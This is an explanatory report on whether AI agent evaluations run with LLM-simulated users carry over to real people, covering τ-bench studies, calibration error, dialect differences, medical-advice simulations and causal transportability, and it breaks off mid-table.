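# When results against simulated users can be trusted to carry over to real people

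## What is a simulated user, and what does it mean for a result to carry over?

A simulated user is a computer program that takes a person's part in a conversation with an AI system. Developers of chatbots, tutoring programs and customer-service agents test their systems on simulated users, and sometimes train them that way, because real people are slow and expensive to recruit. The result of a test is usually a number, such as the share of customers whose problem the system solved. That number measures how the system did with a program, but most readers want to know how it will do with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, complain that researchers often assume, without checking, that results carry over from one to the other.

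Whether a result can be trusted to carry over depends partly on which people it is meant to apply to. The *target population* is the real people, in their real setting, that a claim is about, such as the customers of one airline or students who use a maths tutor at home. Paid volunteers who act as airline customers are only a stand-in for that population, though a closer one than a program.

### Why developers simulate users

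A fixed list of questions can test a system that answers once, but not one that holds a conversation, because what a user types next depends on the system's last reply. Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, point out that training has the same problem, since a system that learns by trying out different lines of dialogue soon departs from the recorded conversations. Both testing and training therefore need a person or a program to reply to the system.

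Collecting conversations from real people takes money and time. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowd workers $20 an hour to work through maths problems and draft documents with nine language models. The 909 conversations averaged more than twenty minutes each and cost about $10,000 in total, while simulating the users cost less than 3% as much. For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) needed two to three hours from each of 146 participants to collect 2,124 conversations. A program can complete the same number overnight by running them in parallel.

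Human studies are also hard to repeat. Dou and colleagues note that nobody can keep the same pool of users from one round to the next, so ratings from different rounds are not directly comparable. With a simulator, researchers can test next year's system using the same model, prompt and settings, at least until the company that hosts the model retires it. Simulation also avoids harming real people through errors such as giving a patient the wrong dose or losing a customer's savings. Wang and colleagues also cite privacy, since simulation reduces the need for sensitive data from real users.

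### Talking and rating

A simulator can produce the user's turns, and it may also rate the system afterwards. Zhou and colleagues keep these two roles separate. Dou and colleagues go further and treat the rater as a third component, alongside the simulator and the system. The rater can be another language model or a formula that compares the outcome with a correct answer. In their set-up, the simulator also has information that the system lacks, such as the recipient of an email or the user's preferred tone. Without this difference in information, the system could finish the job without talking to the user.

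The two parts can go wrong independently. A program might write messages just as a customer would and then give every conversation top marks.

### From agendas to language models

The first simulators came out of research on spoken dialogue systems, programs that helped callers find a restaurant or hotel. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) traces them to probabilistic models from 1997, which reproduced statistical patterns in users' behaviour. Simulators built on hand-written rules came later. This report calls both kinds *rule-based simulators*, meaning that their turns follow written rules or a fitted statistical model.

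The best-known design, from *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007), gives the simulated user a goal and an agenda. The goal holds constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre of town) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with one entry for each constraint, one for each request, and a goodbye at the bottom. The simulator takes a turn by removing one or more entries from the top, and each reply from the system adds new entries to the top.

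In the worked example, the simulated user asks for a bar serving beer. The system mishears, offers a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulated user's stack of pending replies now has a correction ("beer") on top and an answer about price below it. The simulated user therefore gives the correction first and doesn't answer the price question until the system has got the drink right. This delay looks quite human, but it results only from the order of the stack.

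This simulator works with abstract moves rather than sentences, and its designers set its few probabilities by hand, without data from real users. They needed a simulator because training their system took on the order of ten thousand dialogues, and recorded collections held about a thousand. After training on simulated dialogues, the system talked with 40 real people and found a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations.

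Researchers then tried neural networks that learn user behaviour from data. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), a survey, describes these as harder to interpret and as needing many training examples. Large language models (LLMs) removed much of the need for such examples, and most current work uses an *LLM simulator*, a simulated user played by an LLM.

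The quick way to make a simulated user is to write a prompt for a language model. The prompt in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) gives the model a goal and a description of users, who make typos, tend to be lazy because typing takes effort, and do not give everything at the start. It ends with a warning not to overdo these behaviors. Dou and colleagues also put a profile in the prompt that describes what a particular user knows and how that user writes.

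Models prompted to play users make odd ones, because companies train them to be good assistants. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model to play the user. They took 384,336 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, and trained a small language model to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. The model, UserLM-8b, also learned to predict when the user would leave. It learned from whoever happened to be in the data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a simulator built from a similar collection, which covers only people who talked with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024.

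In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that prompted models keep to the task but write unnaturally polished prose, while earlier fine-tuned models sound natural but drift from the task. They fine-tuned their own model, UserLM-2.0, then trained it further by trial and error, rewarding it for conveying the whole task and for fooling a detector that they retrain as the model improves. By their criteria, which combine task coverage with naturalness, 46.2% of its conversations were usable, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real users.

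### One task from τ-bench

Much of the evidence on simulated users comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tasks built at the company Sierra. The system under test plays a service agent for a shop or an airline, with a written policy to follow and software tools that read and change a database. An LLM plays the customer, which cost $0.23 per task in the original paper.

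Zhou and colleagues reproduce part of a conversation from one retail task. GPT-4o plays Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier, following instructions that the system cannot see. It opens by saying that the purifier is not working well. The system asks for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if the customer has it. GPT-4o gives the name and ZIP code but says it does not remember the order number. The system uses its tools to find the order in the database. GPT-4o then confirms that it wants to return only the purifier and get the refund through PayPal. The system still has to call the tool that records the return.

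A program decides whether the system passed by comparing the database at the end with the state that the task's author marked as correct. It gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, and no one reads the transcript. A system that sent back a second item as well would get 0, even if it had been polite throughout. The check is easy to run, but it doesn't measure how the customer felt about the service.

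GPT-4o took three turns to play a customer, and a person playing the same customer took eight. The person typed in fragments, ran into an authentication error, and could not say which order it was.

Because the customer is a program, τ-bench can also repeat each task and count how often a system succeeds every time. A real customer would remember the earlier attempts. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, extended the benchmark with voice calls and a banking domain with 698 internal documents. It still judges the text tasks in banking by the final database. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. GPT-5.2, the best model at release, passed 25.5% of the new banking tasks on a single try and 9.3% when it had to succeed on all four tries.

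### Notation for the gap

Write V_S(a) for the average result of system a with simulated users, and V_H(a) for its average result with the target population. On τ-bench each result is 0 or 1, so these averages are success rates. The *score gap* is the difference:

b(a) = V_S(a) − V_H(a)

A positive gap means the simulation overestimated the system's performance. On τ-bench, for example, most general-purpose LLM simulators produced higher success rates than real people did.

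V_S(a) is defined only once the simulator is specified. Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o on coding and maths problems that a simulated user brought to it in conversation. The same GPT-4o model scored 74.6% with a prompted simulator and 57.4% with their fine-tuned one.

If an LLM rates the simulated conversations and people rate their own, the gap b(a) reflects differences between the raters as well as differences in how the users behaved. Applying the automatic rating to the human conversations as well can separate the two. Zhou and colleagues could isolate the effect of user behaviour on τ-bench's success rate because they replaced the simulator with 451 people and kept the system and the database check the same.

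### Five things that might carry over

"The result carries over" can mean at least five things, some more demanding than others. The most demanding is that the *level* of a score carries over. For example, a system that solves 80% of cases in simulation will solve about 80% for customers. This requires b(a) to be near zero. A developer choosing between two systems may need only the *size of the difference* between them, or just its *sign*, meaning which one is better. A *ranking* of many systems is a collection of signs, one for every pair. The fifth claim is about the *existence or absence of a failure*, and does not concern averages.

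Take two invented systems:

| | Simulated users (V_S) | Real people (V_H) | Score gap (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| System B | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| A minus B | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Both levels are badly wrong. The size of the difference is wrong too, since simulation doubles it. Yet A really is better than B, and a developer who picked A on the simulated scores picked correctly. The arithmetic behind this is short:

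V_S(A) − V_S(B) = [V_H(A) − V_H(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)]

Any part of the gap that the two systems share cancels out when they are compared. If both gaps were 15 points, the simulation would even get the size of the difference right. The comparison can go wrong when the gap varies from system to system. Suppose B suited the simulator and had a gap of 22 points instead of 10. It would then score 82% in simulation, ahead of A, and the developer would ship the worse product. This variation can reverse a small real difference more easily than a large one, so a ranking can correctly separate the best system from the worst but be useless for ordering the systems in second and third place.

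A single conversation with a simulated user can show that a system is capable of a particular mistake. If the simulated user gets the system to refund the wrong account, a real customer who typed the same messages in the same situation would run the same risk. The conversation doesn't show how often real customers type such messages. Showing that a system doesn't make a mistake is much harder. If a thousand independent conversations produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate with that simulator is below about 0.3%. But those conversations provide no evidence about how the system responds to anything real customers do that the simulator never does.

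### Validity, inside and outside the study

Social scientists have long asked two questions when deciding whether to believe a study. The first, *internal validity*, is whether the study supports its conclusion about the setting it examined. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, shows how a simulated user's mistakes can threaten it. Two annotators checked each conversation for such mistakes. They found mistakes in 40% of the retail conversations and 47% of the airline ones, and in 12% and 13% respectively, the mistake made the task impossible. A success rate counts those failures against the system. Anyone who concluded from them that the system could not process a return would be wrong about the simulation itself, regardless of how real customers behave.

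*External validity* is whether a conclusion holds for people and settings outside the study. If every simulated customer has the order number ready, even a faultless comparison doesn't show which system is better for customers who have lost the email containing it. Zhou and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own human participants, who all lived in the United States, mostly spoke English as their primary language, and were acting out a customer's problem rather than having one.

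It helps to be able to say how differently two groups of users behave. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Say a system asks for an order number. Among real customers 50% give it, 30% have lost it and 20% change the subject; among simulated ones the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%. The event "gives the number" differs by 30 percentage points and no other event differs by more, so the distance is 0.3. (Adding the three differences and halving the total gives the same answer.)

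Real transcripts usually give only a lower bound on the distance between the distributions of real and simulated user turns, based on the events someone chose to count. Zhou and colleagues found that 29.0% of people's turns were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so the distance is at least 0.28.

If one fixed rule scores every conversation between 0 and 1, the size of the score gap b(a) is at most the total variation distance between the system's conversations with simulated users and its conversations with real ones, tool calls included. For a pass-or-fail score, this follows immediately because passing is an event. The bound is often too loose to be useful, since the distance counts every difference and most differences have no bearing on a refund. If simulated customers always wrote "please" and real ones never did, the distance would be 1, but the score gap could still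 be zero.

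## How far do scores with simulated users differ from scores with real people?

The most direct way to measure the score gap is to keep the system, tasks and scoring fixed and change only the user. This is expensive because it requires a study with real people. Three studies from 2026 used this method, two in customer service and one in medical advice. In all three, systems generally scored higher on average with users simulated by prompted language models than with real people, by about 5 to 26 percentage points.

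### Replacing the program with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 τ-bench tasks, 115 for a retailer and 50 for an airline, with GPT-5.2 as the system being tested. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to read each task's instructions and play the customer. Each of three separate groups covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

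GPT-5.2 passed the database check in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and its highest score was 77.8%, a gap of 14.2 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because the margin of error on the human figure is only about four points. But this is the largest overestimate among 31 simulators, so it shouldn't be treated as typical.

The transcripts suggest why the system had an easier time with simulated users. People often typed three words or fewer, which GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-4o included a "please", a "thanks" or a similar marker in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. UserLM-8b, the model that Naous and colleagues trained to play users, gave 4.8 identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and emails, compared with 2.6 for people. A system that gets these details at the start needs to ask fewer questions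 and has fewer chances to make mistakes.

When playing customers, GPT-4o also sounded less certain than real people, and UserLM-8b sounded more certain. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8b hedged in only 3.0% of turns and used phrases like "definitely" in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

Simulated customers were also more forgiving than real people. In one airline task, the system pulled up the wrong booking. The person playing the customer wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and asked the system to add three bags to a booking for a different route. Across all the tasks, GPT-4o switched to a new request or approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. People also used more accusing language than any simulator. These counts cover every turn, whether or not the system had just made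 an error, so only the hand-picked examples link people's complaints to particular mistakes.

Four of the 31 simulators were models that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate people, and all four produced lower success rates than real people did. Zhou and colleagues put this down to poor instruction-following rather than realism. Some of the transcripts support this explanation: UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A lower score is therefore not necessarily more accurate, because a simulated customer who forgets half of the request will make the system fail the database check for a reason that has little to do with real customers.

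### Calibration error

Average scores with simulated users and real people can match because errors on different tasks cancel out. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones with simulated users, and on 80% and 40% with people. If there are equally many easy and hard tasks, both averages are 60%, even though the simulated score is ten points too high on easy tasks and ten points too low on hard ones.

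*Calibration error* catches this. Zhou and colleagues group the tasks by difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two success rates in each group, and average those differences, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |p_S(g) − p_H(g)|

Here p_S(g) and p_H(g) are the success rates with simulated and real users in group g, n_g is the number of tasks in the group and N is the total number of tasks. The result in the invented example is 0.10. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel in the calibration error, so it is at least as large as the overall score gap if both use the same weights.

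In practice the error is almost never zero. Even two groups of people who do the same tasks will differ by chance, and the formula counts every difference as error. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared their three groups of participants with one another to get a benchmark for the simulators.

By that standard the best simulators do well, but which ones those are differs between the paper's two tables. In the full results in the appendix, the human-human figure is 0.081, Claude-3.7-Sonnet matches it, and GPT-4o is close at 0.096, while MiniMax-M2.5 is at 0.188. In the main results table, the human-human figure is 0.069 and MiniMax-M2.5 is the best simulator at 0.088, while Claude-3.7-Sonnet is at 0.216 and GPT-4o at 0.206. These differences are too large to single out any one simulator as well calibrated, and the lowest of 31 noisy estimates probably makes its simulator look better than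 it is. Both tables do show a few simulators close to the human-human figure and GPT-3.5-turbo far from it, at 0.339 in one and 0.582 in the other.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues also summarise how closely a simulator resembles people in a single number, the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the unweighted average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how the user gives information, how the user asks for or expresses clarity, and how the user reacts to errors. The fifth measures how closely a model's ratings of the system match people's. The sixth is calibration error, reversed so that higher is better.

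Each behaviour score is itself an average over several countable features, such as the share of polite turns. For a feature with value M for the model and H for people, the match is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

which equals 100 when the two values are the same. GPT-4o's 49.0% of polite turns against 15.3% gives a match of about 48. Its 1.0% of short turns against 29.0% gives about 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.9 when compared with one another. Newer and stronger models were not reliably better at simulating people. For example, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 59.9, while the older Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 73.3.

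Calibration error makes up only a sixth of the index, so the index may mislead anyone who wants to predict a success rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet had almost the same calibration error in the main table (0.122 and 0.123), but their index scores were ten points apart. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether the other five-sixths of the index help with prediction.

### What the customers thought

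After each conversation, participants filled in a survey about how it had gone. Zhou and colleagues had language models answer the same questions about the same conversations, so any difference came from the rating and not from the user's behaviour. GPT-5.1's overall score was higher than the participants' by 18% of the scale. Its rating of how human-like the system felt was higher by 55% of the scale, but its rating of task success was slightly lower than theirs.

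The results of the database check also differed from participants' judgments. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were nearly the same whether the conversation passed or failed.

Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the check misses most of what users care about. That seems right for service quality but is less clear for success. Customers can't see the database, so someone told that a return has gone through will probably report a success, and a real customer would discover the problem only when the refund failed to arrive. A customer may also see a failure where the check records a pass, because the system correctly refused a request that company policy forbids. The 14-point gap therefore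 measures a difference in correct database records, and a company can't use it to estimate how much a simulator would overestimate customer satisfaction.

### Telling the simulator to be more difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct for overly helpful simulated customers by prompting GPT-5-mini to play a less helpful customer on 50 tasks. Their persona prompt, based on their own findings, told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

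| | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
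| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and early disclosure moved closer to the human figures. Uncertainty had been close to the human figure but rose to about twice that. Emotion fell, even though the prompt had asked for frustration. Calibration error, which matters most to anyone using the score, rose by more than half.

This test used one model, one prompt and 50 tasks, so it doesn't show that persona prompts always make simulators worse. But a developer who saw only the drop in politeness would have concluded that the new simulator was better, and would have needed the human success rates to learn that it wasn't.

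### The same simulator, different people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied how much the difference between scores with simulated users and scores with real people depends on who the real people are. They also used τ-bench, but only its retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the system throughout.

They first changed only the simulator. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% when another copy of GPT-4o did, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies could therefore report 67% and 76% for the same product because they used different simulators.

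To choose 18 tasks for the comparison with people, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o on both sides of the conversation, then took three tasks from each of the six success levels, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The simulated success rate on these tasks is therefore 50.0% by construction. This figure, rather than the 67.8% from the full set, is the right baseline for the human results.

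Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four tasks. The system succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, so the score gap was about 5 points, while the calibration error was 15.1 points (0.151 on the scale used above). Most of the calibration error came from two groups of tasks. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded. The simulated success rate was too low in the first group and too high in the second, so the two errors largely cancelled in the average.

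The results also differed by dialect. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, by their own description:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
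| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated score of 50.0% was almost exactly right on average for speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Nothing in the simulated conversations would have shown which group the score was accurate for.

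The difference between the dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It also grew with age. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Because the researchers recruited by race and dialect together, the study can't separate the effect of how people write from other differences between the two groups.

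Average scores with simulated users and real people can also be close even when the conversations fail for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and decided who was at fault. They blamed the system for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and the user for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the system for 24.5% and the user for 62.2%. A developer who fixed only the faults that came up in simulation would leave most of the failures with people unfixed.

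### How much of the error is luck?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks. Part of that result, however, probably comes from how they measured difficulty.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a task succeeds. A task with a true success rate of 30% will still fail all five about 17% of the time. So when researchers select tasks that failed every run, some are really that hard and others were unlucky. The unlucky ones will tend to do better next time, whether the customer is simulated or a real person, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

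The size of the effect depends on how the true success rates vary across tasks. If every rate between 0 and 100% is equally common, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7, which is about 14% for no successes and 86% for five. Even if people behaved exactly like the simulator, they would succeed in about 14% of their attempts at the "0%" tasks. Averaged over the six levels, selection alone would produce a calibration error of about 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 points the study found. If tasks instead tend to be either nearly always solved or nearly always failed, selection would produce an error closer to 5 points.

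Regression to the mean explains only part of the gap on the hardest tasks, where people succeeded 30.8% of the time, about twice the rate this calculation predicts. It has almost no effect on tasks in the middle. The expected rate for the "60%" level is 57%, far above the 39.0% that people achieved. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks therefore seems better supported than the underestimate on the hardest ones, although each level contains only three tasks. The dialect result is more reliable than either, because it compares people with people on the same set of tasks.

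A second experiment in the study has the same problem. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to use fewer polite phrases and reran the simulation on the 18 tasks. Eleven tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which they read as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But if the true rates are evenly distributed, about eleven tasks should change level on a rerun with the same prompt. The new prompt also seemed to reduce calibration error for some groups, such as Indian participants (by 6.2 points), and increase it for others. Those figures come from re-sorting the tasks after five new runs, so they are weak evidence that the wording mattered.

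Researchers can easily remove the error caused by task selection by using one set of simulated runs to choose the tasks and a fresh set, with the same prompt, to estimate the simulated success rates. Any remaining error must have another source.

### Patients and medical advice

A simulated user has much more opportunity to behave unrealistically in medicine, where the user makes the final decision, than in τ-bench, where the outcome depends on whether the system changes the database.

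Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and history, drawn from ten scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were considering. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they normally would, which was usually a search engine or a health website.

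The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, gave it the same scenarios, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario, for 300 conversations in all.

| | Model alone | Simulated patients with a model | People with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
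| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The gap between scores with simulated patients and scores with real people was at least 13 points for the course of action and at least 26 for the conditions. For the course of action, the score was almost the same whether the model received the scenario directly or through a simulated patient, but it changed when a real person took the simulated patient's place.

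In 16 of the 30 human conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the person never mentioned further symptoms. People also often failed to use what they were told. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more, but barely a third of participants put one in their final answer. The simulated patient had the further advantage of GPT-4o's extensive medical knowledge, and an instruction to have none may do little to stop the model from recognising a good answer.

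The simulated patients also varied too little. Each of the 30 pairings of a scenario with a model had ten simulated conversations, and in 26 pairings the ten answers about what to do were either all right or all wrong. Running GPT-4o ten times with one prompt is more like asking one patient ten times than asking ten patients. The 300 conversations therefore contain less information than 300 independent ones would, and the study's margin of error of 5.6 points on the simulated average is probably too small. Real people phrase things differently from one another, and the phrasing can greatly affect the advice they get. Two participants sent a model very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

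A simulation with the wrong average might still show which scenarios are dangerous. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line that predicts people's success in each scenario from the simulated patients' success. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. Because almost all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means roughly that people did 33 percentage points better in the scenarios that the simulation always got right than in those it always got wrong. That would be a useful signal, but with ten scenarios per model the uncertainty is nearly as large as the slopes, and for Command R+ it is larger. For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative, so a developer could not have used these simulated patients to find the conditions that people would miss.

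The three models date from 2024. Newer models would presumably do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether the people using them would also do better.

### People playing a part

The participants in these studies were acting on written instructions and had no real parcel to return or headache to ask about, so they are an imperfect standard for judging a simulator.

Participants can make mistakes that a real customer could hardly make, such as misreading the instructions and asking for the wrong lamp. A real customer may lose the order number or change their mind, but has no instructions to misread. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user for 62.2% of the failed human conversations, citing causes that included misunderstandings and partial compliance with the task. To the extent that these users misread the instructions, the human success rate is too low and the simulator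 looks worse than it is.

Other features of role-play make the participants too easy to serve. Someone who is paid to finish a task has no refund at stake and little reason to get angry. Zhou and colleagues also removed conversations if GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the customer badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a trial on 51 conversations, this filter rejected 15, six of which a human judge would have kept. The filter probably removed some careless work, but it may also have removed some realistic impatience.

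In the medical study, using participants instead of real patients could bias the results in either direction. If the model asks whether their neck is stiff, participants can only reread the scenario, whereas someone with a real headache could check. But real patients may also be frightened or in pain, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave this out.

GPT-5.2's 63.6% success rate comes from paid Americans playing customers. With actual customers, the gap could be larger or smaller than 14 points. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) has since used all 495 of these same conversations as its reference for how human customers behave, and rewards simulated users for resembling them. Simulators built that way will pick up any peculiarities of the role-players.

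Each customer-service study also tested only one system with people. Zhou and colleagues tried a second system, Gemini-3.1-Pro, with five of their simulators, which ranked in roughly the same order on the User-Sim Index. But no people talked with Gemini-3.1-Pro, so we don't know its score gap or whether a simulated comparison would pick the better of the two systems.

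## What must be the same in simulation and reality for a result to transfer?

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people and found that the same simulated score was almost exactly right for one group of Americans and more than ten points too high for another. A developer who relies on such a score is therefore assuming something about how the simulated users resemble the real ones. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) show how to state such assumptions precisely. They complain that researchers usually list "threats", meaning reasons a result might fail elsewhere, and rarely state what would have to be true for it to hold. They attribute this partly to reputation, since listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites others to attack it.

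Their theory concerns two populations, such as the residents of two cities, where researchers have run an experiment in only one. A result is *transportable* if researchers can compute it for the other population from their stated assumptions and the data they have. Here, the developer experiments on simulated users and wants to know the result for real users.

### Causal graphs

A *causal graph* is a drawing of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from age to recovery means age directly affects recovery, and leaving it out means assuming it doesn't. Each variable has a *mechanism*, a rule that sets its value from the variables with arrows pointing to it and from unobserved factors. The graph is useful even when nobody knows the rules.

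Researchers represent an experiment by replacing one variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaving the others unchanged. They write this as do(), so P(y | do(a)) is the probability of outcome y when the experimenter chooses a. This can differ greatly from how often y follows a when the experimenter only observes. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic where doctors give drug 0 to older patients, none of whom recover, and drug 1 to everyone else. If we set the free parameter in their example to 0.1, drug 1 looks much better because 37.5% of the patients who take it recover. Yet 40% of all patients would recover if everyone took drug 0, and only 30% if everyone took drug 1.

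A company's logs can mislead in the same way if customers with difficult cases tend to end up with one particular system. Simulation avoids this problem because the developer decides which system each simulated user talks to.

### The graph of a conversation

The graph for a conversation needs the developer's choice of system, the task, the user's traits, the turns on each side, the outcome and the rating. *User traits* are whatever is fixed about a user before the conversation, such as expertise, dialect or patience. The arrows are as follows:

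| Variable | What directly affects it |
|---|---|
| Each user turn | Task, user traits, conversation so far |
| Each system turn | Choice of system, conversation so far |
| Outcome | Task, whole conversation |
| Rating | User traits, outcome, whole conversation |

On τ-bench, the conversation determines the final state of the database because it includes the system's tool calls, and the task determines which state counts as correct. The user's traits therefore affect whether the task succeeds only through what the user types. Traits also affect the user's rating directly, since a patient customer and an impatient one may score the same service differently.

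The *response mechanism* is how a user with particular traits produces the next turn, given the task and the conversation so far. In a person it involves memory, mood and surroundings, whereas an LLM simulator generates the turn from a prompt and a transcript.

Pearl and Bareinboim turn a graph like this into a *selection diagram* by adding nodes that mark where the two populations may differ. Each selection node points to one variable whose mechanism, or the unobserved factors behind it, may differ between the two. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, compare the nodes to switches that change one environment into another. The variables without a selection node matter most, because leaving out a node assumes that simulation and reality work alike at that point. A cautious researcher could put a node on every variable, but then the simulation would provide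 no information about real users.

### The condition and the formula

Pearl and Bareinboim start with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, they can estimate the New York result by averaging the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in that group.

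To generalise this, let P describe simulated users and P* real ones, and let s* mean that the selection nodes are switched to "real". A set of variables Z is *S-admissible* if, once we have set the system and know Z, learning whether the user is real tells us nothing more about the outcome:

P(y | do(a), z, s*) = P(y | do(a), z)

We can check this on the diagram without any data. After we delete any arrows into the choice of system, Z has to block every path from a selection node to the outcome. Knowing a variable in the middle of a chain of arrows blocks that chain, but knowing a variable that two others both affect opens a path between them. For example, a message may be short because the user is impatient or because the simulator writes short messages for everyone. If we know only that the message was short, finding out that the user was simulated changes our guess about the user's patience.

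When Z is S-admissible and fixed before the conversation starts, the result for real users follows in three steps:

P*(y | do(a)) = P(y | do(a), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(a), z, s*) × P(z | do(a), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) × P*(z)

The second line splits the users by z. In the third, we drop s* from the first factor by S-admissibility, and we drop do(a) from the second because z was already fixed and the choice of system can't change it. The result is the *transport formula*. Its first factor comes from simulation, and its second is the share of real users with each value of z.

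Other formulas can work when this one doesn't. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) reports that the general test for whether a formula exists is necessary and sufficient, so if the test fails, no formula exists without further assumptions. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a formula whenever there is one. The difficulty for simulated users is deciding where the selection nodes go.

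### If only the traits differ

Suppose the only selection node points to user traits. The simulator then has the wrong mixture of users, but each kind of user behaves realistically. The traits are S-admissible, so the transport formula applies. The only human data it requires is how common each trait is among real users, so a survey might be enough and nobody has to try the new system.

Take an invented system and divide its users into terse ones and others:

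| | Share of simulated users | Share of real users | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse users | 20% | 60% | 50% |
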